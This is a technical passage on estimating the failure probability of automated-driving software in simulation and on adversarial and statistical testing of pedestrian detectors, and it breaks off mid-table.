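A long search by a capable algorithm that finds no failure is evidence of safety, even without a proof, to the extent that the search would have found a failure if one existed. Suppose a team thinks it equally likely that a certain type of failure exists or does not. If the search has a 90 per cent chance of finding such a failure when it exists, finding none lowers the probability that it exists from 50 to 9 per cent. If the search has only a 10 per cent chance, the probability falls only to 47 per cent.

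The number of runs is a poor guide to that detection rate. In the experiment by Corso and colleagues, both searches had the same number of iterations, but the plain search missed two types of failure that the other found. If the team had ruled out pedestrians approaching a stationary car as irrelevant, none of the plain search's 25 results would have counted as a relevant failure.

Engineers can estimate the search's detection rate by planting faults in copies of the driving software, for example by delaying the brakes or making the detector ignore white clothing, and counting how many the search exposes. If it finds 45 out of 50, the estimated rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent lower limit of about 80 per cent. Finding all 50 would raise the lower limit to only 94 per cent. If the same search has also found 18 genuine faults, a rate of 90 per cent suggests that there were about 20 and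 that two remain.

This is better evidence than a count of runs, but the calculation assumes that genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Engineers can plant only faults they have thought of, and some of these are easy to find. A delayed brake, for example, lowers the margin in almost every run, whereas the failure in low sun occurs without warning. Faults found in earlier cars on the road are a fairer benchmark. The calculation also estimates the number of faults, not the risk from them.

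A falling discovery rate is the weakest of the three arguments. Estimates from an adaptive search are biased, as described earlier, and the results of Corso and colleagues show how badly they can mislead. In the plain search, all 25 failures were of the same type. Because no type appeared exactly once, a Good-Turing estimate of the probability of a new type would be zero. With the changed reward, 10 of the 25 failures belonged to types that the plain search had never produced. A flat discovery curve is more persuasive if several searches with different rewards and starting points level off at the same set of failures, although they may still share a simulator and a scenario format and miss the same failures.

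If a search with a high detection rate on realistic faults finds no failures, the team has a reason to raise θ, the prior confidence in conservative Bayesian inference. But no formula converts the detection rate into θ, because θ concerns the failure rate in traffic and the team measured the detection rate on faults it had selected.

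## Estimating the probability of failure in simulation

A falsification algorithm can find a scenario in which the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, but an acceptance criterion limits how often such failures may happen. To estimate the failure rate, the tester has to draw scenarios at random from the exposure distribution, or draw them from another distribution and correct for the difference.

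### Plain random sampling

In the simplest method, which statisticians call naive Monte Carlo, the tester draws n scenarios with the frequencies they have in real traffic, runs them all and divides the number of failures by n. If the true failure probability is p, the relative standard error of the estimate is

√((1 − p) / (n·p))

For rare failures, the relative error of the estimated failure probability is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so an error of 10 per cent takes about 100 failures. If the car fails in one scenario in a million, the tester needs 100 million runs. At ten seconds each, that is 32 years of simulated driving. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule as n ≈ 1/(p·ε²), where n is the number of runs, p is the probability of failure and ε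 is the relative error.

With a standard error of 10 per cent, about a third of estimates will still be off by more than 10 per cent. Staying within 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 384 million runs. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) derives a more cautious sample size that does not assume normally distributed errors, and it comes to 2 billion runs.

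A tester who needs only an upper limit on the probability of failure can stop much earlier. If 3 million runs produce no failures, the zero-failure rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the probability is at most one in a million.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and gives each one less weight. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and Q(x) its probability in the simulated test. F(x) is 1 if the car fails in x and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is

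p = Σ P(x)·F(x) = Σ Q(x)·[P(x)/Q(x)]·F(x)

The right-hand side is the average of P(x)/Q(x) over failing runs when the tester draws scenarios from Q, with every other run counting as zero. The ratio W(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is the weight of the run, and the estimate from n runs is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ)·F(xᵢ)

Suppose low sun makes up 2 per cent of real driving and the tester raises it to 50 per cent of the runs. A run in low sun has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and any other run has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, all of them in low sun, the estimated probability of failure is 50 × 0.04/1,000, or 0.2 per cent.

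Sampling from the altered distribution can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose that it makes 10 per cent of runs fail and that each failing run has a weight of 0.00001. The estimate averages 0.1 × 0.00001, which is again one in a million. The squared relative error is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1·n), or 9/n, so a relative error of 10 per cent requires 900 runs. Plain sampling needs about 110,000 times as many for the same precision.

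### A failure mode that the sampler misses

The derivation holds only if Q gives some probability to every scenario in which the car can fail. Suppose the car in the last example has a second, equally likely way of failing, in heavy rain, and Q never produces heavy rain. The true probability is now two in a million, but the 900 runs still give about one in a million, with a reported standard error of 10 per cent. More runs would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

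The result is hardly better if the altered distribution produces heavy rain very rarely. Suppose it produces a rain failure once in 100 million runs. Each rain failure then carries a weight of 100, so the estimate is correct on average over all possible repetitions. But almost every set of 900 runs contains no rain failure and gives an estimate of half the true value. The rare set that contains one gives an estimated failure probability of about 11 per cent.

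*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimated probability of failure can be too low without any warning in the results. In its example, a single normally distributed input causes a failure when it is either very high or very low, and the tester samples around the high threshold. With thresholds of 4 standard deviations above the mean and 3 below it, the estimate would be about 44 times too low, because the sampler would reach the low threshold only about once in 800 billion runs.

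A tester can limit the damage by drawing some of the runs from the ordinary exposure distribution. If a tenth of them do, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents wild estimates, but a failure mode with a probability of one in a million still turns up only about once in 10 million runs. It is better to find the modes beforehand, for instance by falsification with several different rewards, and give each a share of the runs.

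### The cross-entropy method

The ideal altered distribution contains only failing scenarios, in the same proportions as on the road. Every run would then fail with a weight equal to the failure probability p, so a single run would give p exactly. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing p, so practical methods approximate it.

The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as the average speed of the surrounding cars. It draws a batch of scenarios, selects the most dangerous (for example, the top 1 per cent), and adjusts the parameters to make similar scenarios more likely. The next batch is more dangerous, and the procedure repeats until many runs cross the threshold for failure. The tester then fixes the parameters and uses the resulting distribution for importance sampling.

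O'Kelly and colleagues applied this to a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of motorway in California with six vehicles. Five imitated human drivers from recorded traffic, and a neural network drove the sixth. They tested two networks, one that relied mainly on lidar and one that also used rendered camera images to steer. They counted an event as dangerous when the time to collision fell below a small threshold. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous events per million runs for the lidar network, with standard errors.

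| Threshold (seconds) | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report that the cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain sampling. The gain in precision was smaller. The variance fell by a factor of 2.5 at 0.14 seconds and did not fall at 0.20 seconds. The 100,000 runs also exclude the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs that the method needed to learn the distribution. With all 600,000 runs, plain sampling would have had a standard error of about 4.6 at the lowest threshold, roughly half that of the cross-entropy method.

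The lidar network was used partly to tune the algorithm, so the camera network is a fairer test. Simulations with the camera network ran about 15 times slower, and the learning took only 20,000 runs. With 50,000 further runs, the cross-entropy method estimated 59 ± 18 events per million at the lowest threshold, while plain sampling with 50,000 runs estimated 113 ± 46. Here the cross-entropy method was more precise than plain sampling even with the learning runs counted.

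Its estimates for the camera network were lower than those of plain sampling at all four thresholds, in one case by more than half (190 ± 31 against 432 ± 90). Chance could explain this, especially as the four thresholds share the same runs, but a sampler that misses some failures would also produce this pattern.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. If the score f is the smallest time to collision in a run, and L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K are ever stricter thresholds ending at the one that defines failure, then

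P(f < L_K) = P(f < L₁) · P(f < L₂ | f < L₁) · … · P(f < L_K | f < L_{K−1})

Six steps with a probability of 10 per cent each multiply to a probability of one in a million. The tester starts with a batch of ordinary runs, discards the safer ones and replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones. The algorithm then changes each copy slightly, consistent with the exposure distribution, and keeps only changes that leave the run below the current threshold. The share of runs that fall below the next threshold is the next factor in the product.

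About 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total, would give a relative error of 10 per cent if all the runs at each level were independent. Real applications need more runs, because the copies resemble one another until the algorithm has changed them many times. The method needs no weights and no family of distributions, but it can miss a failure mode. For example, if none of the runs in an early batch leads towards heavy rain, small changes to the surviving runs may never produce it.

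In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used splitting to test OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system sold by Comma AI. OpenPilot had by then covered more than 10 million miles on public roads. They ran it in the simulator CARLA on a motorway with five other vehicles and changing weather. Each run lasted at most ten seconds, and a time to collision below 0.1 seconds counted as a failure. They used about 160,000 plain runs as the reference.

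OpenPilot failed in roughly one run in 10,000. Each ten-second run covers 200 metres at 20 metres per second, so Norden and colleagues convert this rate to one failure per 1,250 miles. The conversion assumes that all motorway driving resembles the simulated scene. The reference estimate is also imprecise despite its 160,000 runs, because at that rate they contain only about 16 failures, which gives a standard error of 25 per cent.

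For the rarest events, splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of plain runs. Plain sampling was better for events more common than one in a thousand. Norden and colleagues then trained a neural network on the failures that splitting had found and used it for importance sampling. This reduced the variance about a hundredfold, even counting the runs used for splitting.

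The failures were also useful to engineers. In one, direct sunlight blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software made poor use of this warning and accelerated into the car. Failures caused by rain were about twice as likely as those in direct sun. The real failure rate may be lower, because the simulated OpenPilot lacked the radar and driver monitoring that most cars with the system have.

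### Neural bridge sampling

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard thresholds of splitting with gradual ones. At each stage, a run that is still safe keeps some probability, which shrinks as its score rises above the failure threshold. The algorithm can then use the slope of the score to move runs towards failure instead of changing them in random directions. The failure probability is a product of ratios between neighbouring stages, and the method estimates each ratio from the overlap, or bridge, between the two stages' distributions. A neural network reshapes the distributions so that they overlap more.

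The table shows the typical relative error over ten repetitions, calculated from the mean squared errors that Sinha and colleagues report. On each task, all methods had the same number of runs, between 50,000 and 100,000. The figures for the racing programs leave out any systematic error, because the true rate was uncertain.

| Task | Failures per million | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge |
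|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 240 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing program A | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program B | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did worse than plain sampling on the hill task, where the failures occupied a thin, irregular region that small random changes explored poorly. The controller had been formally proven to always succeed from a standing start. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and it failed 16 times in a million.

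The two racing programs had almost the same average score, 903 and 899 points, but one failed more than twice as often as the other. A developer comparing only the averages would have had no reason to prefer either. None of these tasks involved software from a real car, and even the best method's estimates were off by a third or more on the racing programs.

### Estimators that err on the safe side

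A safety argument can tolerate an overestimate of the failure probability better than an underestimate, so the method of Arief and colleagues aims for an upper bound. It assumes orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that making any input more extreme never turns a failure into a safe run. Suppose a following car stays safe when the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s² and then at 4 m/s². Under this assumption, it also stays safe for every pair of milder values, so one run is enough to classify a whole region of the parameter space as safe.

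The method first runs a batch of scenarios and marks as safe every scenario that the safe runs show to be safe. It treats all other scenarios as failures, including untested ones. A neural network then learns a smoother boundary that still encloses this whole failure region. The method finds the most likely point in each part of the enclosed region and uses importance sampling around all these points together. Because the enclosed region contains every real failure, its estimated probability is an upper bound on the probability of failure, apart from a controlled sampling error.

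In an example with two inputs and two failure modes, a cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one mode. Its estimates were about 50 per cent too low, but its reported relative error was below 5 per cent in most cases. Splitting gave estimates 30 to 40 per cent too low. A cross-entropy method with two normal distributions did well, but a tester would have to know that two were needed. The upper bounds of Arief and colleagues were always above the true value.

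They also simulated a car following a human driver for 60 seconds, during which the driver in front made 15 random accelerations. By their calculation, checking whether the crash probability is below one in 100 million would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. Plain sampling produced no crashes in this experiment, so the bound can't be checked against an independent value.

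The guarantee holds only if the inputs have a known normal distribution and the failures are monotone. Arief and colleagues expect that they can extend the method to mixtures of normal distributions and to other distributions without heavy tails. They describe the car-following test as only close to monotone. The pedestrian crossing in the worked example on falsification is not monotone, because slowing the pedestrian causes a collision but slowing them further avoids it. A detector that fails only when the sun is about 7 degrees above the horizon also breaks the condition. For such systems, the bound can be too low, as can the estimates it is meant to replace.

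### Traffic trained to cause crashes

The methods described so far mostly deal with short scenes. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to make the car under test crash during longer drives (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Most vehicles behave normally most of the time. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them more likely to carry out a dangerous manoeuvre, and importance-sampling weights correct the estimated crash probability for this.

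Such a network is difficult to train because almost nothing in ordinary traffic is relevant to a crash. Feng and colleagues removed all the moments when no crash was possible within about a second and joined the rest. In one training experiment, this discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, whereas the same algorithm made no progress when trained on all of it.

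They measured the gain by how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

| Simulated road | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million tests | 91,000 tests | 2,100 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million tests | 3,760 tests | 2,370 times |

On the motorway, the car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 tests with the trained traffic and 1.58 of every 10 million with ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the experiment, as did the types of crash and the speeds at impact. The comparison used 234 million ordinary tests, an exceptional number in this literature, but they contained only about 37 crashes, so the crash rate estimated from them has a standard error of about 16 per cent. The comparison could detect an estimate that was half the true value,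 but would be unlikely to detect one that was 15 per cent too low.

In one variant of the training, the algorithm learned from traffic that it was making more aggressive. The final estimate was too low, although the crash rate had risen steadily during training, which looked like success. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the training data with a fixed policy. They also drove a real car on test tracks among virtual vehicles, and reported an acceleration of 1,000 to 100,000 times across all their experiments.

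Later work uses the technique for somewhat different purposes. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies it to tests in which the traffic adapts to the vehicle under test. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the *Nature* study as evidence that learning algorithms can expose failures. This is a weaker claim than saying that a crash rate is unbiased, and a test can support it without weights.

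### From failure probabilities to injuries per hour

To calculate risk from the probability of failure in a scenario, the manufacturer also needs to know how often the scenario occurs and how severe its consequences are. In 2021, de Gelder and colleagues modelled the risk of a type of scenario as the product of the expected values of exposure, controllability and severity. According to Putze and colleagues, de Gelder's group estimated exposure from recordings of experienced drivers on a prescribed route, and controllability and severity from simulation.

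In a hypothetical calculation for a car, the car's simulated response gives the probability of a collision, and an injury model gives the expected number of people hurt.

| Scenario | Occurrences per hour | Collisions per million occurrences | Injuries per collision | Injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
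| Pedestrian crosses, normal light | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Pedestrian crosses, low sun | 0.02 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Total | | | | 0.68 |

Low sun accounts for 1 per cent of pedestrian crossings but more than half of the total risk. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends either using conservative estimates for such high-risk scenarios or dividing them into smaller ones. It separately treats failures that are not tied to a distinct event. For example, if a car sometimes brakes unnecessarily in heavy rain, the relevant figures are the share of driving time with heavy rain and the rate of false braking during it.

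Suppose the acceptance criterion is one injury per million hours. The validation target for the simulation could then be an upper 95 per cent limit below 1 for the total. If each collision probability has a standard error of 10 per cent, the limit is about 0.75, so the car passes when only the simulation's sampling error is considered.

A manufacturer can also set a target for each scenario. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) defines the acceptance criterion for a set of conditions as a limit on the probability of hazardous behaviour given those conditions. Multiplying that probability by the exposure to the conditions gives the probability of the hazardous scenario. If the manufacturer allots half of the permitted injuries to crossings in low sun, the target allows collisions in at most about 28 of every million such crossings (0.5 / (0.02 × 0.9)). The simulated rate of 20 per million meets that target.

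*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a tolerable rate for each severity level and applies it to each scenario type separately. The assessor needs the exposure of each type and the probability of each concrete scenario within it. The assessor also has to divide the tolerable rate among the types, as with several behaviours that lead to the same harm.

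### Errors in the exposure distribution

More simulation makes the collision probabilities more precise but does not improve the exposure figures. Suppose the rate of 0.02 crossings in low sun per hour comes from four crossings in 200 hours of recordings. At the upper 95 per cent limit for that rate, 0.046 per hour, the total rises from 0.68 to 1.14 injuries per million hours and the car fails. If the team records 800 hours and sees 16 such crossings, the limit drops to 0.030 and the total to about 0.87, which leaves some room for sampling error in the simulation.

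If the estimated frequency of a scenario is wrong, its contribution to the failure probability is wrong by the same factor. Errors in the distribution of conditions within a scenario can have a much larger effect, because rare failures lie in the tails of that distribution. Suppose that the braking of the car ahead follows a normal distribution and that, under the team's estimate of it, the car under test fails only in the hardest one in a million braking manoeuvres. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than estimated, the true failure probability is almost eight times as high, though ordinary braking data would hardly show the error in the standard deviation.

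The exposure figures also depend on the vehicle, as in the earlier lorry example. Putze and colleagues raise this objection to the 2021 calculation, which took exposure from human drivers. If a cautious car left such long gaps that other drivers cut in twice as often, the first row of the table would double.

Better data on local traffic can reduce some of these errors. Sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit supply data on the speed and direction of every road user for simulations at the University of Michigan's test track, according to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023). Sinha and colleagues point to methods that address the remaining uncertainty by calculating the highest failure probability over a range of plausible exposure distributions.

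With importance sampling, the tester can try out such alternatives by keeping the existing runs and changing only their weights. In the earlier example with 50 failures in 1,000 runs, suppose new recordings put low sun at 3 per cent of driving instead of 2. The weight of each failure rises from 0.04 to 0.06, and the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The tester needs new runs only if scenarios that the old sampler rarely or never produced become important under the revised distribution.

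## Adversarial tests of machine-learning components

The estimates so far require simulating a whole car, with a road and traffic around it. Testing a pedestrian detector on its own takes far fewer resources. Engineers give it pictures in which people have marked every pedestrian and measure its recall, the share of those pedestrians it finds. In an adversarial test, an engineer or an algorithm alters the pictures to lower the detector's recall.

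### Ways to disturb a picture

The best-known alteration changes every pixel slightly. Given a picture x, stored as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, the algorithm looks for the change δ that maximises the detector's error without changing any value by more than a small bound ε. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) cites work from 2014 in which changes too small for the human eye to see fooled a neural network.

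Small adversarial changes to an image work because their effects add up across many values. Take a simplified detector that multiplies each of the 1.8 million values in a 1,000 by 600 colour picture by +1 or −1 and adds the results. If every value shifts by ε in the worst direction, the sum changes by 1.8 million × ε. If each value instead shifts by ε up or down at random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the sum typically changes by about 1,340 × ε, where 1,340 is roughly the square root of 1.8 million. The worst-case change therefore has about 1,340 times the effect of random noise of the same size. Real networks are more complex, but they too respond much more strongly to chosen changes than to random ones.

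A printed patch can completely change the part of the image it covers but leaves the rest unchanged. The algorithm that designs it averages over many distances, angles and lighting conditions so that the pattern still works when a moving camera films the printed patch. Testers alter objects in the same way, for example by putting stickers on a road sign.

Natural disturbances need no search. A common formula for fog mixes each pixel's true brightness J with the brightness of the fog A, depending on the distance d:

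I = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd))

With β at 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 22 per cent of the original contrast. Testers simulate glare, rain and motion blur with similar formulas. They often apply each disturbance at several strengths and average the results, but that average does not estimate the failure rate on the road. If a detector misses 2 per cent of people in clear air and 30 per cent in fog, the plain average is 16 per cent. If 0.5 per cent of encounters happen in fog and the rest in clear air, the rate on the road is about 2.1 per cent.

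Image generators can add rare situations to a test set, such as a person in a wheelchair at dusk. Someone has to check the labels afterwards, because a generator may blur or remove a labelled person, in which case the detector would be correct to report no one. Tests of simulator realism address how closely a detector's response to generated images matches its response to photographs.

### Where SOTIF ends and cybersecurity begins

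A table in the introduction to ISO 21448 assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electronics. The same table assigns the effects of weather, other road users and roadside infrastructure to ISO 21448. In the 2021 draft of ISO 21448, ISO acknowledged that security risks can also cause hazardous behaviour, but did not cover them.

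Mohseni and colleagues classify a manipulated picture as a security problem because someone is exploiting a weakness on purpose. By that rule, a sticker that somebody puts on a stop sign to deceive cars falls under ISO/SAE 21434, while mud, snow or a sticker advertising a band falls under ISO 21448. The detector may receive almost the same picture in each case, so a test result can serve both analyses. The manufacturer still has to assess separately how often the picture arises by accident and how easily an attacker could produce it.

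An attack becomes evidence about SOTIF once the team shows that something ordinary has the same effect. Suppose a patch beside a crossing makes the detector lose a pedestrian. The team replaces the patch with each of 3,000 photographs of real posters, sampled in proportion to how often they appear near crossings. If 60 of them also hide the pedestrian, about 2 per cent of posters are triggering conditions, and the team can multiply that rate by the exposure to posters. If none of them hides the pedestrian, the zero-failure rule gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.1 per cent of posters have the effect. The original patch still belongs in the security analysis.

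A worst-case pixel pattern is much weaker evidence about exposure. Suppose the simplified detector fails on about one in 30,000 noisy copies of a picture, which puts the point of failure four standard deviations away. A chosen change 335 times smaller than the noise would reach it. A detector can be very reliable in noise and still fail under an invisible attack, and no camera would produce the attack's pattern by chance. The attack can still help the team decide where to look. If much smaller changes make the detector fail on pictures of people in dark coats than on other pictures, the team has a reason to photograph dark coats in poor light.

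The inference is more direct for fog or glare, provided the tested strength occurs within the operational design domain. The formula must also reproduce the effects that influence the detector's output. The formula above, for example, omits the glow that headlights produce in fog.

### What a robustness certificate proves

Testing can miss the worst change to an image. Formal verification tries to prove that no change within a set bound alters the detector's output. One method passes a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value.

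Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. It reports a person if its score is positive:

score = max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.6) + 0.1

The first term lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the second between 0 and 0.3, so the lowest score these ranges allow is 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.1, and the method cannot rule out a miss. But the two extremes cannot occur together, and the true minimum is +0.1, so the network always reports the person. A failed proof may therefore result from a loose calculation rather than a weak network. An exact method has to examine both cases for each "max" in which either argument could be the larger, and 50 such terms can produce 2⁵⁰ combinations. Mohseni and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Shallow models with few sensor inputs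 are easier to verify.

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical certificate instead. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes a majority vote of the network's answers. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, the vote cannot change unless the picture changes by at least

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is a length, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values. If σ is 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "person", p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and R is about 0.62. The table compares this length with those of other changes to a 1,000 by 600 picture.

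| Change | Length |
|---|---|
| Largest change that the certificate covers | 0.62 |
| Every value shifts by one of 255 brightness steps | 5.3 |
| A patch of 100 by 100 pixels changes completely | up to 173 |
| Fog shifts every value by 0.2 | 268 |

The certificate does not cover the patch, the fog, or even a shift of one brightness step in every pixel value. It applies only to the voting version of the network, so the car would have to run the network on 1,000 copies of every frame. It also covers only a single answer about a whole image. A detector reports the positions of several people, so testers need an extended version of the method.

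Both kinds of proof apply only to the pictures that the team checked and to pictures that differ from them by small pixel changes. They show that the network's answer stays the same under those changes, but not that it is correct, so a network can have a valid certificate for a picture in which it overlooks a pedestrian. If the team draws 3,000 pictures from the exposure distribution and the network has a correct answer and a certificate for every one, the team can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the same holds for at least 99.9 per cent of such pictures. Most of that evidence comes from the correct answers on representative pictures. The certificates add evidence of robustness to small pixel changes, which matters more for security than for SOTIF.

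A proof about fog has to use fog as the variable. The fog formula reduces the number of unknowns from 1.8 million to one, β, and the team can try to prove that the detector finds a given pedestrian at every value of β up to 0.03. Such a proof covers a range of visibility that testing can only sample, but it applies to the formula, so its relevance to the road depends on how well the formula describes real fog.

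### A current detector in fog

Results by situation can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested YOLOv12, a recent object detector, on BDD100K, a dataset of 100,000 labelled driving images. They trained it on 70,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others, using the dataset's labels for weather and time of day. They did not alter any images, so the test covers natural conditions, not attacks.

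| Situation | People found | People missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

The foggy pictures contain only 22 of the labelled people, fewer than one in a thousand. If the detector had missed all of them, overall recall would still have been 65.3 per cent, so a manufacturer that set a target only for overall recall would not notice the problem in fog.

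Twenty-two people are a small sample. If each were an independent trial, the 95 per cent interval for recall in fog would run from about 8 to 45 per cent, still well below the figure for clear days. But people in the same picture share the same fog and camera, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The counts also weight every labelled person equally, whether or not the car would have to brake for them, so the 35 per cent that the detector missed is not the rate at which a car would overlook pedestrians in its path.

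A team that finds such a weakness has to work out its cause. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) distinguishes three errors in a trained model. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right answer, the training images may be a poor sample of the world, or the training procedure may stop at an inferior solution. Adding images of fog addresses the second error but does little about the other two. If fog completely hides the pedestrian from the camera, only a different sensor or a lower speed will help.

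### How certain is a recall figure?

Herd and colleagues express their results in subjective logic, a form of probability theory that keeps lack of evidence separate from evidence against a claim. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures,

b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W)

W is usually 2. The expected probability is b + a·u, where a is the value assumed before any evidence, often 0.5. For people in fog at dawn or dusk, the uncertainty u is 2/24, or 0.083, and the expected recall is 25 per cent. Raising a from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the expected recall from 22 to 28 per cent. On clear days, the same change hardly matters because u is only 0.0005. With a single missed truck in fog at night, plain recall would be zero. The expected recall is 33 per cent, but u is 0.67, so this figure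 depends mostly on the assumed value.

The method then combines the situations according to how often each occurs. The expected recall for people is still 65.3 per cent, but the uncertainty is 21 times as high because the calculation keeps the uncertainty about rare situations and how often they occur. If the car cannot determine with certainty which situation it is in, the method splits each observation between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, a miss with an 80 per cent probability of having occurred in fog and a 20 per cent probability of having occurred in clear air counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in clear air.

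The method depends on correct labels for the situations. Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as coming from worse conditions and concluded that such errors mainly blur the differences between conditions and don't produce falsely precise figures. Their own formulas suggest a greater danger for rare situations, where wrong labels could make an estimate much too high and also make it look better supported. If just 1 per cent of the clear-day results were labelled as fog at dawn or dusk, the expected recall in fog would double to about 51 per cent and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03.

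Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics*, objected to using single figures such as recall as evidence that a model meets a safety requirement. In their experiments, such figures tended to overestimate performance. In an example that Fraunhofer published to explain the work, a measured recall of 98 per cent fell to a cautious estimate of 96 per cent after allowing for measurement uncertainty. Allowing also for doubts about calibration (whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) reduced it to about 95 per cent. The estimated share of missed objects therefore rose from 2 to about 5 per cent, and a calculation of vehicle risk starts from the misses.

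The uncertainty u depends only on the number of observations, not on their relevance. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tested a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The formula gives an uncertainty of 0.0008, and would do so even if every cone had stood in bright sunshine. They therefore added uncertainty for what they did not know about the quality of the data, though how much to add is a matter of judgement.

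Herd and Heinemann also updated the opinion while the detector ran in a simulator. In each frame, a monitor checked whether the detector had missed more than a set share of the nearby cones. Confidence rose slowly while the misses stayed within this limit and fell at once when they exceeded it. The researchers chose this rule over standard Bayesian updating so that the argument would respond quickly to unfavorable evidence. The result is better suited to raising an alarm than to comparison with an accepted failure rate. The monitor also relied on the simulator for the cones' true positions, and a car on the road doesn't have that information.

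*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) places such calculations in a four-level hierarchy of uncertainty. For a pedestrian detector, the first level could be the chance variation between one frame and the next, and the second the limited confidence that 22 observations allow. The third is doubt about whether the evidence is complete, for example because the test set contains no scenes with low sun. At the fourth, nobody knows enough about how failures arise to assign a reliable probability, so the argument depends on qualitative judgement. A larger test of the same kind helps only with the second level.

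### From missed frames to a collision

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames, and the car hits the pedestrian if the detector misses ten frames in a row. For any given ten consecutive frames, the probability of this would be 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰, if the misses were independent. With the same error rate, it would be 1 in 100 if a miss in one frame always meant misses in the other nine.

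Misses tend to cluster. In an interview about SOTIF and machine learning, an expert at the testing company UL Solutions explained that a model that mislabels an input will mislabel it the same way every time. Successive frames of a pedestrian against a low sun are nearly the same input. If the probability of missing the first frame is 0.01 and the probability that another miss follows a miss is r, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01·r⁹.

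| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10²⁰ |
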